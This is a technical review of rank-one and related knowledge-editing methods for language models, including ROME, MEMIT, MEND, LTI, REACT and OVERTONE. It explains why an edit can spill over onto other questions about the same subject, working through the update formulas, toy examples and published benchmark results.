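Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the output that the edit should produce for the subject and the block's current output. Λ is this difference divided by a single number. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the model already uses. ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text, using all tokens, not just names.

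The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W minimize ‖WK − V‖², the squared error in mapping the old keys K to their values V. This implies WC = VKᵀ. They then look for the matrix Ŵ that minimizes the same error subject to Ŵk* = v*. Enforcing that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, which rearranges to the update. The old values V cancel out, so the update can be computed even though nobody has a record of them.

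Multiplying the edited matrix by any key k shows what the edit does to it:

Ŵk = Wk + α(k)(v* − Wk*), where α(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number α(k) is the share of the edit that key k receives. It is 1 for k* itself.

A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit the block returns every key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 3). The gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 3), and the edited matrix is

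Ŵ = [[0, 0], [3, 1]]

| Key | Share of the edit, α | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0.9, 0.44), a nearby key | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.44) | (0, 3.14) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The nearby key gets almost the same output as the edited subject, and the unrelated key's output doesn't change. This fits the benchmark results if Amazon's key is far from Microsoft's, because the edit would then have little effect on a question about Amazon's founder.

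In a real model C is not the identity, and this difference helps protect other subjects. Suppose instead that k* = (1, 1). If C is the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the edit. If the model uses the first direction much more heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the shares become 0.1 and 0.9, so ROME puts most of the change where there are fewer old keys to disturb.

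Wang and colleagues restate the update as two goals: to return v* at the target subject's last token and to change the output as little as possible for other keys. Neither goal covers other facts about the target subject.

### Why the relation can't affect the lookup

The vector for "Microsoft" initially depends only on that token and its position. In the models discussed here, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so each layer can add information only from vectors at that position or before it. At every layer, those vectors contain nothing about later words. The edited block's key at "Microsoft" therefore contains nothing about the words that follow, however deep the block is.

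Compare three prompts:

- Microsoft is founded by
- Microsoft is headquartered in
- Microsoft was founded in the year

All three have the same key at "Microsoft", so the edited matrix must return the same vector for all three. That vector is v* or very close to it (the key for a bare "Microsoft" may differ slightly from the average k*). The edit was meant to make the model retrieve the new vector when someone asks who founded Microsoft, but the model retrieves it whenever a sentence starts with "Microsoft".

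A better formula for Ŵ would not help, because any matrix gives one output for one input. AlphaEdit's projection can't solve this problem either, because it protects keys that the model already uses, while the edit works by changing the output for the subject's key.

The relation could affect the lookup if ROME read its key at a later token, such as "by". Meng and colleagues tried other positions in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the last subject token. Earlier and later tokens gave worse generalization, worse specificity or both. But their specificity test used only other subjects, so it measured whether an edit left those subjects unchanged, not whether it changed the answers to other questions about the edited subject.

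### Questions that put the relation first

The argument holds exactly only when the prompts are identical up to the end of the subject's name, and many prompts about the same subject differ before that point. In "The color of Eiffel Tower is", an example from Wang and colleagues, the relation comes before the subject, and the key at "Tower" may well reflect it. In "When was Microsoft founded?", the relation is split around the subject, so "When was" can affect the key but "founded" can't.

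Here the edit's effect depends on how far the earlier words move the key. If they move it only a little, as from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.44) in the example, the block still returns nearly the whole edit. If they move it a long way, the edit has less effect. The equations don't determine how far the key will move.

ROME's design makes the harmful case more likely. It averages the key over random texts and tunes v* to work after random texts, so that the edit still works when the context changes. "The color of" is also text in front of the subject, and using random texts does nothing to stop the edit from applying after such words.

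The results suggest that the key often stays close enough to the edited one for the edit to take effect. Wang and colleagues report that a ROME-edited GPT-J tends to complete the Eiffel Tower prompt with "New York", the edit target. This result is weaker evidence than the identical keys of subject-first prompts, because later layers also contribute to the error.

### MEMIT spreads out the change but keeps the key

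MEMIT has the same weakness. Meng and colleagues compute its keys from the subject with random text in front, as in ROME. MEMIT first finds a vector z that produces the new answer when it replaces the subject's vector at the last edited layer, L. It then edits the feed-forward blocks one layer at a time, assigning layer l the fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining gap between the subject's vector at layer L and z. In GPT-J, where MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 gets a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 gets all that is left.

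The change to each matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the differences between MEMIT's target outputs for them and the current outputs. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME but includes an extra factor, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME requires the edited weights to map k* exactly to v*, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the squared error, which allows a compromise between new and old associations. With a single fact and the numbers from the earlier example (W = C₀ = I), MEMIT's formula maps k* to (0.5, 1.5), halfway between the old output and v*. When MEMIT edits several layers, later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

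The softer condition might explain why MEMIT overfits less than ROME on GPT-J, but it can't be the full explanation, because MEMIT overfits more than ROME on Llama-2-7B. With either method, the lookup contains no information about a relation that comes after the subject.

### One prompt to prevent essence drift

ROME has a safeguard for the subject's other properties. Meng and colleagues noticed that an edit can change what kind of thing the subject is, which they call essence drift. In one test, they used constrained fine-tuning to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland. The edited model described the island as a campus housing the University of Edinburgh's medical school.

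The penalty in ROME's loss is meant to prevent this. The prompt "Microsoft is a" is likely to be followed by words such as "company", so keeping the prediction unchanged should preserve the model's representation of what Microsoft is. The appendix gives the penalty a weight of λ = 100, although the printed loss omits it. With this weight, the search can stop early only if the divergence on this prompt is below 0.0005.

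But even a heavy penalty on changing the prediction for one prompt does little to constrain predictions for others. ROME relies on this, because an edit succeeds only if some vector makes "Steve Jobs" likely after "Microsoft is founded by" while leaving the prediction after "Microsoft is a" nearly unchanged. If preserving the prediction for one prompt also preserved the rest, the edit would be impossible.

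The two-dimensional example can show how the edit affects a question about the founding date. The edit changes the subject's vector from (1, 0) to (0, 3). Suppose the later layers score the answer "Steve Jobs" by taking the dot product of this vector and a readout vector that depends on the question. The readout vectors below are invented, and real layers are not this simple.

| Prompt | Readout vector | Score of "Steve Jobs" before | After |
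|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is a | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft is founded by | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft was founded in the year | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft is headquartered in | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The edit has worked, and the score on the penalty's prompt hasn't changed. But the edit has also raised the score of "Steve Jobs" by 2 points as an answer to the question of what year Microsoft was founded, because the readout for the year overlaps with the readout for the founder. The score of "Steve Jobs" hasn't risen on the headquarters question.

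The penalty doesn't reliably stop the drift it was designed to prevent. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2. One text from the edited GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, while another still mentioned a game studio. GPT-J kept the subject's character better. These are a few selected examples, and the researchers say such drift is hard to measure.

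Essence drift is a different failure from editing overfit. A model can describe an island as a campus without repeating the edit target, and it can give "Steve Jobs" as Microsoft's founding date while still describing Microsoft as a company. The loss that Meng and colleagues published for MEMIT's target vector omits the penalty on essence drift.

### Why fine-tuning and MEND also overfit to the relation

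Fine-tuning can change the same kind of matrix as ROME and still cause different errors. Meng and colleagues limited their fine-tuning baseline to the second matrix of one feed-forward block, in layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. Fine-tuning and ROME differ in which tokens determine the change.

Plain fine-tuning reduces −log P(o* | p), the same quantity as the left-hand term in ROME's loss but without the random texts. It adjusts the weights directly, so every token of the prompt can contribute. For a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the change is

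ΔW = −η Σⱼ δⱼuⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the token positions j. The vector uⱼ is the matrix's input at position j, δⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there, and η is the step size. For a new input u, the output changes by −η Σⱼ δⱼ(uⱼ · u). The edit therefore affects any later token whose input resembles the input at some token of the edit prompt. Meng and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient, so the formula only approximates their edits.

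ROME's update contains one such product, and its key comes from "Microsoft". Fine-tuning also adds products for "is", "founded" and "by". The prompt "Amazon is founded by" ends in the same words, so the inputs at those tokens are probably similar, and the fine-tuning edit pushes the model toward "Steve Jobs" again. The product for "Microsoft" also pushes the model toward "Steve Jobs" on other questions about Microsoft. This gives a concrete reason for Zhang and colleagues' explanation that these methods map the whole prompt to the new answer.

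Constrained fine-tuning starts from the same gradient, but its cap on weight changes (0.00005 per weight for GPT-J) limits useful and harmful changes alike.

MEND starts from this gradient too. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained small networks to transform each δⱼ and uⱼ before adding up the products. In principle, such a network could learn to suppress the parts of the gradient that cause overfitting. Whether it does depends on its training loss:

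L = c · (−log P̃(y′ | x′)) + KL(P(· | x_loc) ‖ P̃(· | x_loc))

P and P̃ are the model's predictions before and after the edit. x′ is a rewording of the edited question, y′ is its new answer, x_loc is an input whose answer should stay the same, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Mitchell and colleagues chose x_loc at random from the training data. In their example, the edit updates who the UK prime minister is, and the unrelated question is which team Messi plays for.

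A random question will rarely mention the edited subject or relation. The training therefore rewards MEND for giving the new answer to rewordings of the edited question and penalizes changes mainly on unrelated questions. Few of its examples would teach the network to separate "Who founded Microsoft?" from "When was Microsoft founded?" or "Who founded Amazon?" *PropMEND* (2025), which presents a later method built on MEND, calls the structure of MEND's losses a major limitation and also changes the losses.

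This account predicts which prompts are at risk, but not how badly each editor will do. That also depends on the strength of the update, the layer edited and, for MEND, its learned transformation.

### Later layers can still use the relation

The identical key doesn't prove that an edit must overfit. An unedited model also has the same vector at "Microsoft" whether the rest of the sentence is about the founder or the headquarters, and it can answer questions about both. Later layers process the relation words and pick out the relevant property. With a good v*, they would do the same, so the edited model would name Steve Jobs as the founder and still give 1975 as the founding year.

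But ROME's loss doesn't distinguish that vector from one that promotes "Steve Jobs" whatever the question. Both vectors make the new answer likely after the edit prompt, and both can leave the model's predictions after "Microsoft is a" unchanged. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the search for the target vector, not the matrix update. They call the usual objective "under-constrained" because it requires the right output without specifying how the model should reach it.

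They describe the result as a subject shortcut, a direct link from the subject to the edit target that largely ignores the relation. In its complete form,

P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

so the new answer would be about equally likely for every relation r. Their gradient measurements suggest that a path through the relation is still available when the search begins.

Published averages suggest that the shortcut is usually incomplete. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ROME-edited GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 99.4% on the edit prompt, but 48.4% on questions about the subject's other relations. If the shortcut were complete, the two figures would be about the same. Part of the gap could come from prompts that put the relation before the subject, which changes the key, so the gap is an uncertain measure of how much the later layers help.

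The size of the failure also varies by model. On Zhang and colleagues' same-subject prompts, ROME raised the edit target's average probability to 54% in GPT-J, 35% in GPT-2 XL and 22% in Llama-2-7B. The rule that later words can't affect an earlier key holds in all three models, so it can't explain these differences. They must come from the vectors that ROME found, the layers it edited and how the rest of each model used the result.

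## Limiting the strength of the edit and imitating in-context use of the fact

The usual loss for an edit doesn't rule out a shortcut from the subject straight to the new answer. Two possible responses are to limit the strength of the edit, so that it does less damage elsewhere, and to guide the search for the target vector with a better example of how a model should use a new fact. Zhang and colleagues tested four standard defenses against overfitting on EVOKE, found most of them disappointing, and then proposed a method based on the second idea.

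### Smaller changes, larger batches and more layers

Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) allows no single weight to move by more than a limit ε:

‖θ′ − θ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the edit. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit, edits succeeded more often on both the exact prompt and its rewordings, but overfitting got worse. By the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory, the overfitting was severe. (Their text describes EOS as rising when the limit loosens, which would be an improvement under their own formula. Their conclusion and their main results both point the other way.)

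The two extremes on GPT-2 XL are FT-L, with a paraphrase score of 45.64 and a same-subject EOS of 77.07, and plain fine-tuning, which has no limit and scores 85.94 and 51.31. A cap on weight changes can't improve this trade-off much, because it limits useful and harmful changes alike.

Inserting more facts at once with MEMIT barely changed the results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the scores for paraphrase and most overfit tasks declined slightly. Overfitting usually comes from having too few training examples, and the researchers point out that a thousand edits to a thousand subjects still provide very few examples of each subject. The result is also unsurprising because MEMIT finds a target vector for each fact separately and only then combines the facts into one weight change, so the other edits have no influence on how widely Microsoft's vector promotes "Steve Jobs".

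Spreading the update over more layers seemed to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, always ending at layer 8, so a three-layer edit changed layers 6, 7 and 8. With more layers, EOS tended to rise, meaning less overfitting, but the paraphrase score fell slightly.

However, they changed a second setting at the same time. MEMIT's code caps how far the target vector may move from the subject's original vector, and they kept the product of this cap and the number of layers constant, so going from six layers to three doubled the cap. The edits with fewer layers could therefore also be stronger, and either difference might explain the extra overfitting. The cap also seems to affect whether edits succeed. On GPT-2 XL, Zhang and colleagues had to raise it from 0.75 to 1.25 for their main experiments because too many MEMIT edits were failing.

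### Adding sentences to the edit

Data augmentation gave the most informative result, because one version made overfitting worse and another reduced it. MEMIT normally searches for its target vector using the edit prompt and five copies of it with random text in front. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten rewordings of each edited fact and ten facts about the same subject with other relations. In one experiment, the search used five rewordings, such as "Microsoft was established by", with random text in front. The second experiment added five of the facts with other relations, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond".

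The rewordings improved the paraphrase score and made every other score worse. All of these sentences have the same subject and answer, so adding more of them pushes the search further towards ignoring the wording. The easiest vector to find is then one that promotes "Steve Jobs" whatever comes after "Microsoft". Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation.

Adding the other facts improved the scores on all four overfit tasks. A vector that always promotes "Steve Jobs" does badly on the training sentence "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", so including that sentence steers the search away from such a vector.

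Part of the improvement on same-subject questions probably comes from practice on the test format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the extra facts to match the same-subject test prompts and that this directly helps on that task. The gains on the other three tasks are better evidence, since those prompts look different.

The method also needs true facts that the edit should leave unchanged, and finding them takes some care. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, "The Eiffel Tower stands beside the Seine" should not be preserved.

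Each added fact also restricts the search. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the only vector that keeps the score of "Steve Jobs" unchanged after both "Microsoft is a" and "Microsoft was founded in the year" is the original vector, which makes the edit impossible. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the search is much less restricted, but five extra facts cover only a few of the questions people could ask about Microsoft.

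### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that needs no extra facts. They start from the premise that an unedited model can often use a new fact sensibly when the fact is in its prompt, as LLaMA did on RippleEdits. Their method, Learn the Inference (LTI), trains the edited model to reproduce how the unedited model behaves with the fact in its prompt.

The procedure has four steps, shown here for ROME:

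1. The unedited model reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" followed by the edit prompt, "Microsoft is founded by".
2. LTI records two things from this run: the vector at the second "Microsoft" in a chosen layer, and the probabilities of the next token at the end of the prompt.
3. The model then reads the edit prompt alone, with a trial change h added to the edited layer's output at "Microsoft". LTI adjusts h so that this run matches the recorded vector and probabilities while also making "Steve Jobs" likely.
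4. The final h gives the target vector v*, and ROME writes it into the weights with its usual formula.

The second "Microsoft" comes after a full statement of the new fact, so attention can bring that fact into the word's vector. The recorded vector is therefore an example of how the model itself represents a Microsoft founded by Jobs. LTI matches this vector at layer 15 in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B and at layer 30 in GPT-2 XL. These layers come after the edited layer, at about the depth where attention starts carrying information about the subject to the end of the prompt.

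Three losses guide the search. In their formulas, c is the context sentence, p is the edit prompt, v is the subject's vector in the chosen layer, and y is the next token. P′ is the model with the trial change, and P is the model without it.

- Subject representation: L_SRC = KL(P′[v | p] ‖ P[v | c + p])
- Output distribution: L_ODC = KL(P′[y | p] ‖ P[y | c + p])
- New knowledge: L_N = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P′(o* | xⱼ + p)

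The subject loss treats each vector as a probability distribution so that it can use the same divergence as the output loss. The new-knowledge loss is ROME's usual one, with random texts xⱼ in front of the prompt. LTI minimizes the weighted sum

L = λL_SRC + βL_ODC + αL_N

with λ = 0.0625 and β = 0.0325 throughout. The weight α varies from 0.0625 to 0.35, depending on the model and the editor.

The output loss limits how far the search can raise the probability of the new answer. As an invented example, suppose that the unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 60% after reading the context sentence. Leaving out the subject loss and the random texts, the new-knowledge loss is lowest at 100% and the output loss at 60%. Their sum is lowest at about 92% with the weights for ROME on GPT-J (α = 0.0625), and above 99.9% with those for ROME on Llama-2-7B (α = 0.35), where the output loss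 limits the probability much less.

#### Which of the losses matters

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the subject loss and the output loss separately. ROME-LTI still did better than ordinary ROME without the subject loss, though not as well as the full method. Removing the output loss brought it down to about the level of ROME, so the subject loss helps only in combination with the output loss. They suggest that without the output loss, the search again raises the probability of "Steve Jobs" as far as it can, which overrides the match to the subject's vector.

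The choice of layer for the subject loss made little difference. Full ROME-LTI had a higher EOS than ROME with augmented data on all four overfit tasks.

None of LTI's three losses includes a question about another relation of the subject, such as whether the model still gives 1975 as Microsoft's founding year. LTI relies on the assumption that a model that handles the edit prompt naturally will handle other prompts naturally too.

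### The wrong answer falls more than the right one recovers

On same-subject prompts, LTI greatly reduces the edit target's probability, but the right answer gains little.

| GPT-J, same-subject prompts (%) | DP | CAP | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.63 | 6.95 | 80.35 |
| ROME | 54.15 | 1.80 | 6.77 |
| ROME-LTI | 10.18 | 3.52 | 28.38 |

The edit target's probability falls by 44 percentage points and the right answer's rises by less than 2, so nearly all of the lost probability goes to other outputs. The right answer is more probable than the edit target on 130 of the 458 prompts, compared with 31 with ROME and 368 for the unedited model. On average, the edit target is still almost three times as probable as the right answer.

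Llama-2-7B is a better test than GPT-J, which rarely gave the right answer even before the edit and so had little to recover. MEMIT edits cut Llama-2-7B's average probability for the right answer from 42.37% to 8.93%. LTI raised it only to 10.86%, even though it reduced the edit target's probability from 39.09% to 9.06%. With LTI, the model would answer "Steve Jobs" less often when asked what year Microsoft was founded, but it would usually still not answer 1975.

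Zhang and colleagues tested LTI with two editors on three models. The next table shows how much of the damage to same-subject answers LTI undid in each case. The middle columns, calculated from their results, give this as a share of the change the original editor caused.

| Model and editor | α | Rise in DP removed | Loss of CAP recovered | Paraphrase cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 0.0625 | 82% | 33% | 3.0 |
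| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 0.125 | 78% | 6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.125 | 69% | 18% | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.15 | 47% | 57% | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.25 | 41% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 0.35 | 36% | 13% | 4.2 |

In five of the six cases, LTI suppressed the wrong answer more than it restored the right one. The exception was ROME on GPT-2 XL, though the right answer had only 2.3 points to recover.

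The share of the DP rise that LTI removed also falls steadily as α increases. This pattern suggests that much of LTI's benefit comes from pushing the new answer less strongly, though six cases with different models and editors are not enough to establish a rule. If so, LTI partly resembles a norm limit, but with a much better trade-off. It lowers paraphrase scores by 3 to 5 points and leaves efficacy at 100%, whereas FT-L fails on more than half of the paraphrases.

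#### Multi-hop questions

On multi-hop questions, LTI doubles the EOS of ROME-edited GPT-J, from 34.91 to 69.83. Zhang and colleagues also claim that LTI improves AMS, which compares the correct answer with the original one. But among the overfit tasks, their tables report AMS only for multi-hop questions, where it fell in all six comparisons. For ROME on GPT-J, it fell from 80.92 to 77.43. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 17.96% to 17.17%, while that of the original answer rose from 3.65% to 6.43%. Since the correct answer did not become more likely, the improvement in EOS comes from the edit target becoming less likely.

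The Bhamdoun example looks more encouraging. After either a ROME or a MEMIT edit, GPT-J answered "Portugal" when asked for the capital of the town's country. With LTI added, both versions answered "Lisbon", though the MEMIT-LTI version went on to describe Porto as another name for Lisbon.

Zhang and colleagues note that LTI depends on the unedited model's ability to use a fact from its prompt, so it may work poorly on models that do this badly or still answer with the old fact. They also note that it suits facts that can be written as a subject, relation and object, and they leave less structured knowledge to future work.

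### Deciding when an edit applies

LTI changes what the model retrieves for the subject, but the model still retrieves the changed information for every question about that subject. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to apply the edit only when a prompt requires it. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a trained component that alters the model's internal vectors as the model runs.

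The first phase of REACT finds a direction for the edit. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the edit makes Google the creator of the Apple A5 chip. REACT uses 512 pairs of sentences about the chip that differ only in whether they name Apple or Google. It records the model's vectors for both sentences in each pair and summarizes them with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies. A learned linear transformation then combines the two summaries into one vector r for each layer, which Zhong and colleagues call the "belief shift".

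The second phase adds this vector while the model processes a prompt:

h′ = h + m · sign(hᵀr) · r if Φ(h) > 0.5, and h′ = h otherwise

Here h is the model's current vector, m is a learned strength, and Φ is a classifier that acts as a gate. The sign depends on which way h already points along r, so a positive m pushes h further in that direction. The gate compares a vector from a prompt that announces the edit with one from the same prompt without the announcement, and opens if the two are similar enough after a learned transformation. In principle, the gate could open for "Who founded Microsoft?" and stay closed for "When was Microsoft founded?"

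Zhong and colleagues use EVOKE to measure spillover to other questions. The table compares REACT with MEMIT and with GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights. The rewording scores come from CounterFact and count only cases where the new answer is the model's top choice.

| Model and editor (%) | Rewordings answered | Same subject, DP | Same subject, CAP | Same subject, EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
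| Llama-3.1-8B, REACT | 82.17 | 0 | 30.02 | 98.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 1.02 | 13.44 | 56.14 | 93.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 52.3 | 60.30 | 25.26 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REACT | 83.3 | 0 | 26.08 | 88.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRACE | 0.85 | 13.48 | 36.99 | 79.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 38.0 | 42.65 | 23.33 | 30.13 |

REACT eliminates the wrong answer while still handling most rewordings. This would be a much better result than LTI's, except that the right answer is again less probable than it should be. The paper's table has no row for the unedited models, so GRACE is the best available substitute. GRACE gives the new answer to only about 1% of rewordings, which suggests that it hardly affects anything beyond the exact edit prompt. If GRACE's same-subject scores are close to those of the unedited model, REACT cuts the right answer's probability on Llama from about 56% to 30% and also pushes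 the edit target's probability below its normal level.

A closed gate would have left both probabilities unchanged, so REACT seems to be altering the answers to these questions. Zhong and colleagues attribute the moderate CAP scores to deliberately cautious updates. This argument doesn't work for same-subject questions, where a cautious method would keep the model's original answer, which is the right one.

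REACT's scores are also not exactly comparable with the other editors'. Every other editor's same-subject EOS corresponds to a whole number of EVOKE's 458 prompts, but REACT's 98.15 on Llama falls between 449 prompts (98.03%) and 450 (98.25%). Its multi-hop scores don't fit EVOKE's 822 prompts either. Most likely, REACT's scores come from a different selection of prompts or a different way of averaging, so small differences from the other editors mean little. The gap between REACT and MEMIT is too large for this alone to explain.

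The paper describes EVOKE as having two separate parts, one with 1,031 entries and a same-subject part with 458. The same-subject task therefore uses different edits from the other tasks, as the prompt counts had suggested.

Zhong and colleagues present the gate as central to the method, but their ablations only change the number of sentence pairs and replace the principal component analysis with a random choice of pairs. Neither ablation shows how much the gate or the learned strength contributes to the reduction in overfitting. REACT also needs much more computation than ROME. Its added component has about 1 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, and training it together with the gate took 52 GPU-hours per model. Zhong and colleagues say that the best results on a new dataset usually require further training.

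### Editing first and consolidating afterwards

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the edit, but focuses mainly on whether the model uses the new fact when it writes a full answer. It first fine-tunes the second feed-forward matrix in five layers on a chain of reasoning that the model itself wrote, followed by the new answer. The training stops pushing a token's probability up once it passes 1.6 times its value before the edit.

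The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each edited question and receives a reward for each, with 70% of the weight on matching the new answer. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in a row to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4.1 judge the complete answers. After the first stage, which limits the strength of the edit, the model gave the new answer to only 3.3% of the edited questions. After the second, it gave the new answer to 67.1% of them and to 53.4% of the rewordings, so the second stage evidently accounts for most of the edits' success.

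These results give little information about editing overfit. The locality test covers inputs unrelated to the edit, and the score on it fell from 31.8% to 24.2%. Li and colleagues didn't use EVOKE or report a separate score for other questions about the edited subject. They did test EtCon on multi-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark, and it answered 24.2% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 2.7% for a fine-tuning baseline. But answers were marked only right or wrong, so we can't tell how many of the wrong ones repeated the edit target.

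The training gives no particular reason to expect less overfitting on same-subject questions. It rewards the model for saying that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, and a model that answers "Microsoft" to any question about Jobs would earn that reward as easily as one that uses the fact properly. The remaining 30% of the reward comes from rules on format, extra content and consistency, which address a different failure. Without the consistency rule, a model edited to say that the football coach Fernando Santos is an American citizen gave that answer and then immediately corrected it to Portuguese.

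In a more relevant ablation, Li and colleagues trained on the answer alone, without the reasoning. Edits succeeded slightly more often, but locality dropped sharply. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that overfitting comes from learning a bare pairing of prompt and answer.

### Tokens learned at different rates

In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use "overfitting" in another sense, applying it to individual tokens in the new answer. They observe that some tokens need much more training than others. For example, once "Steve" is in place, a model may already give "Jobs" a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of both tokens until the model has learned the harder one, by which time it has trained the easier one too much. They call this heterogeneous token overfitting.

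Learning an answer's tokens at different rates is a separate problem from editing overfit, in which the model gives the new answer to other questions about the same subject. A one-token answer such as "Rome" has no second token to learn at a different rate, but an edited model can still give it as Obama's birthplace. Training for too long may cause both problems. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on new facts, the loss on rewordings kept falling, but the loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact fell at first and then rose above its starting value.

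Their remedy, OVERTONE, replaces the usual target of 100% for each correct token with a mixture:

π_tar = λδ + (1 − λ)π_flt

Here δ puts all the probability on the correct token, π_flt is the model's current prediction π_θ with the least likely tokens removed, and λ sets the balance between δ and π_flt. If the mixture doesn't make the correct token the most probable one, OVERTONE uses δ alone as the target. The loss for each token is max(KL(π_tar ‖ π_θ), ε). Once the KL divergence falls below ε, the loss is constant, so training on that token stops.

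This example uses invented numbers, with λ at 0.2 and ε at 0.01, and leaves out the filtering. For the first token, the model gives "Bill" 80% and "Steve" 1%. "Bill" is still more likely in the mixture, at 64% to 20.8% for "Steve", so OVERTONE uses the full target of 100% for "Steve". For the second token, the model gives "Jobs" 90%, and the mixture raises this to 92%. The divergence is about 0.002, which is below ε, so OVERTONE trains only on "Steve".

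Liu and colleagues tested this with several editors, including LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. On Llama-2-7B-chat, OVERTONE raised LoRA's score on questions that follow from the new fact from 23.34% to 61.16%, and its locality from 30.44% to 87.20%. The score on rewordings fell from 100% to 94.31%. Most of the benefit came from stopping early on each token. With the mixture but without early stopping, the score on questions that follow from the fact reached only 26.60%, and locality only 41.08%.

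The gains were much smaller for editors that already did better without OVERTONE, and one of them, WISE, did slightly worse with it on questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Liu and colleagues also don't report in their main results how often the edit target appears as a wrong answer, so those results can't show whether OVERTONE reduces editing overfit. They included ROME and MEMIT only as baselines, without OVERTONE. Since both methods search for a target vector by raising the probability of the whole new answer, the same stopping rule could in principle apply to that search. It would only limit how strongly the vector promotes "Steve Jobs" after the edit prompt, and wouldn't make the vector depend on the relation.

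## Making the edit depend on the relation

A weaker edit does less harm, but it can still create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer. One research group has tried two methods that build the relation into the edit. RETS writes the edit at the end of the relation, where the model has already processed both the subject and the relation. Causal Path Alignment (CPA) still writes the edit at the subject, as ROME does, but searches for the target vector differently.

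### How far an edited model relies on the subject

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied ROME's search for the target vector in *Unveiling and Eliminating the Shortcut Learning for Locate-Then-Edit Knowledge Editing*, the first version of *Causal Path Alignment*. Across 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they measured the gradient of the loss at each token in the layers above the edit. The gradient indicates how much a small change to a vector would affect the loss. From the first step of the search, it was largest at the last token of the subject ("Microsoft") and the last token of the relation ("by"), and on GPT-J this pattern lasted through all 20 steps.

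They conclude that the search could learn from both positions. The large gradient at "by" is weak evidence for this, because "by" is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Everything that affects the answer has to pass through that token, so the gradient there would be large even if the relation made no difference.

Their comparison of models before and after editing is more informative. They repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, measuring how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored one internal output. For a feed-forward output m, this indirect effect is

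IE(o, θ, m) = P_θ(o | p′, m) − P_θ(o | p′)

where θ stands for the model's weights, o is the answer and p′ is the noisy prompt. They then took the log ratio of the effect after the edit to the effect before it:

RIE = log [ IE(o*, θ_edited, m) / IE(o, θ_original, m) ]

Suppose, for example, that before the edit, restoring one output at "Microsoft" raised the probability of "Bill Gates" from 10% to 14%. After the edit, restoring the same output raises the probability of "Steve Jobs" from 10% to 90%. The effect has grown from 0.04 to 0.8, a factor of 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

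Across 100 prompts, the highest RIE at the last subject token was 4.6 in GPT-J and 4.4 in GPT-2 XL. At the last relation token, the highest values were 2.2 and 2.5, respectively. If these are natural logarithms, the subject's contribution in GPT-J grew about 100-fold and the relation's about 9-fold.

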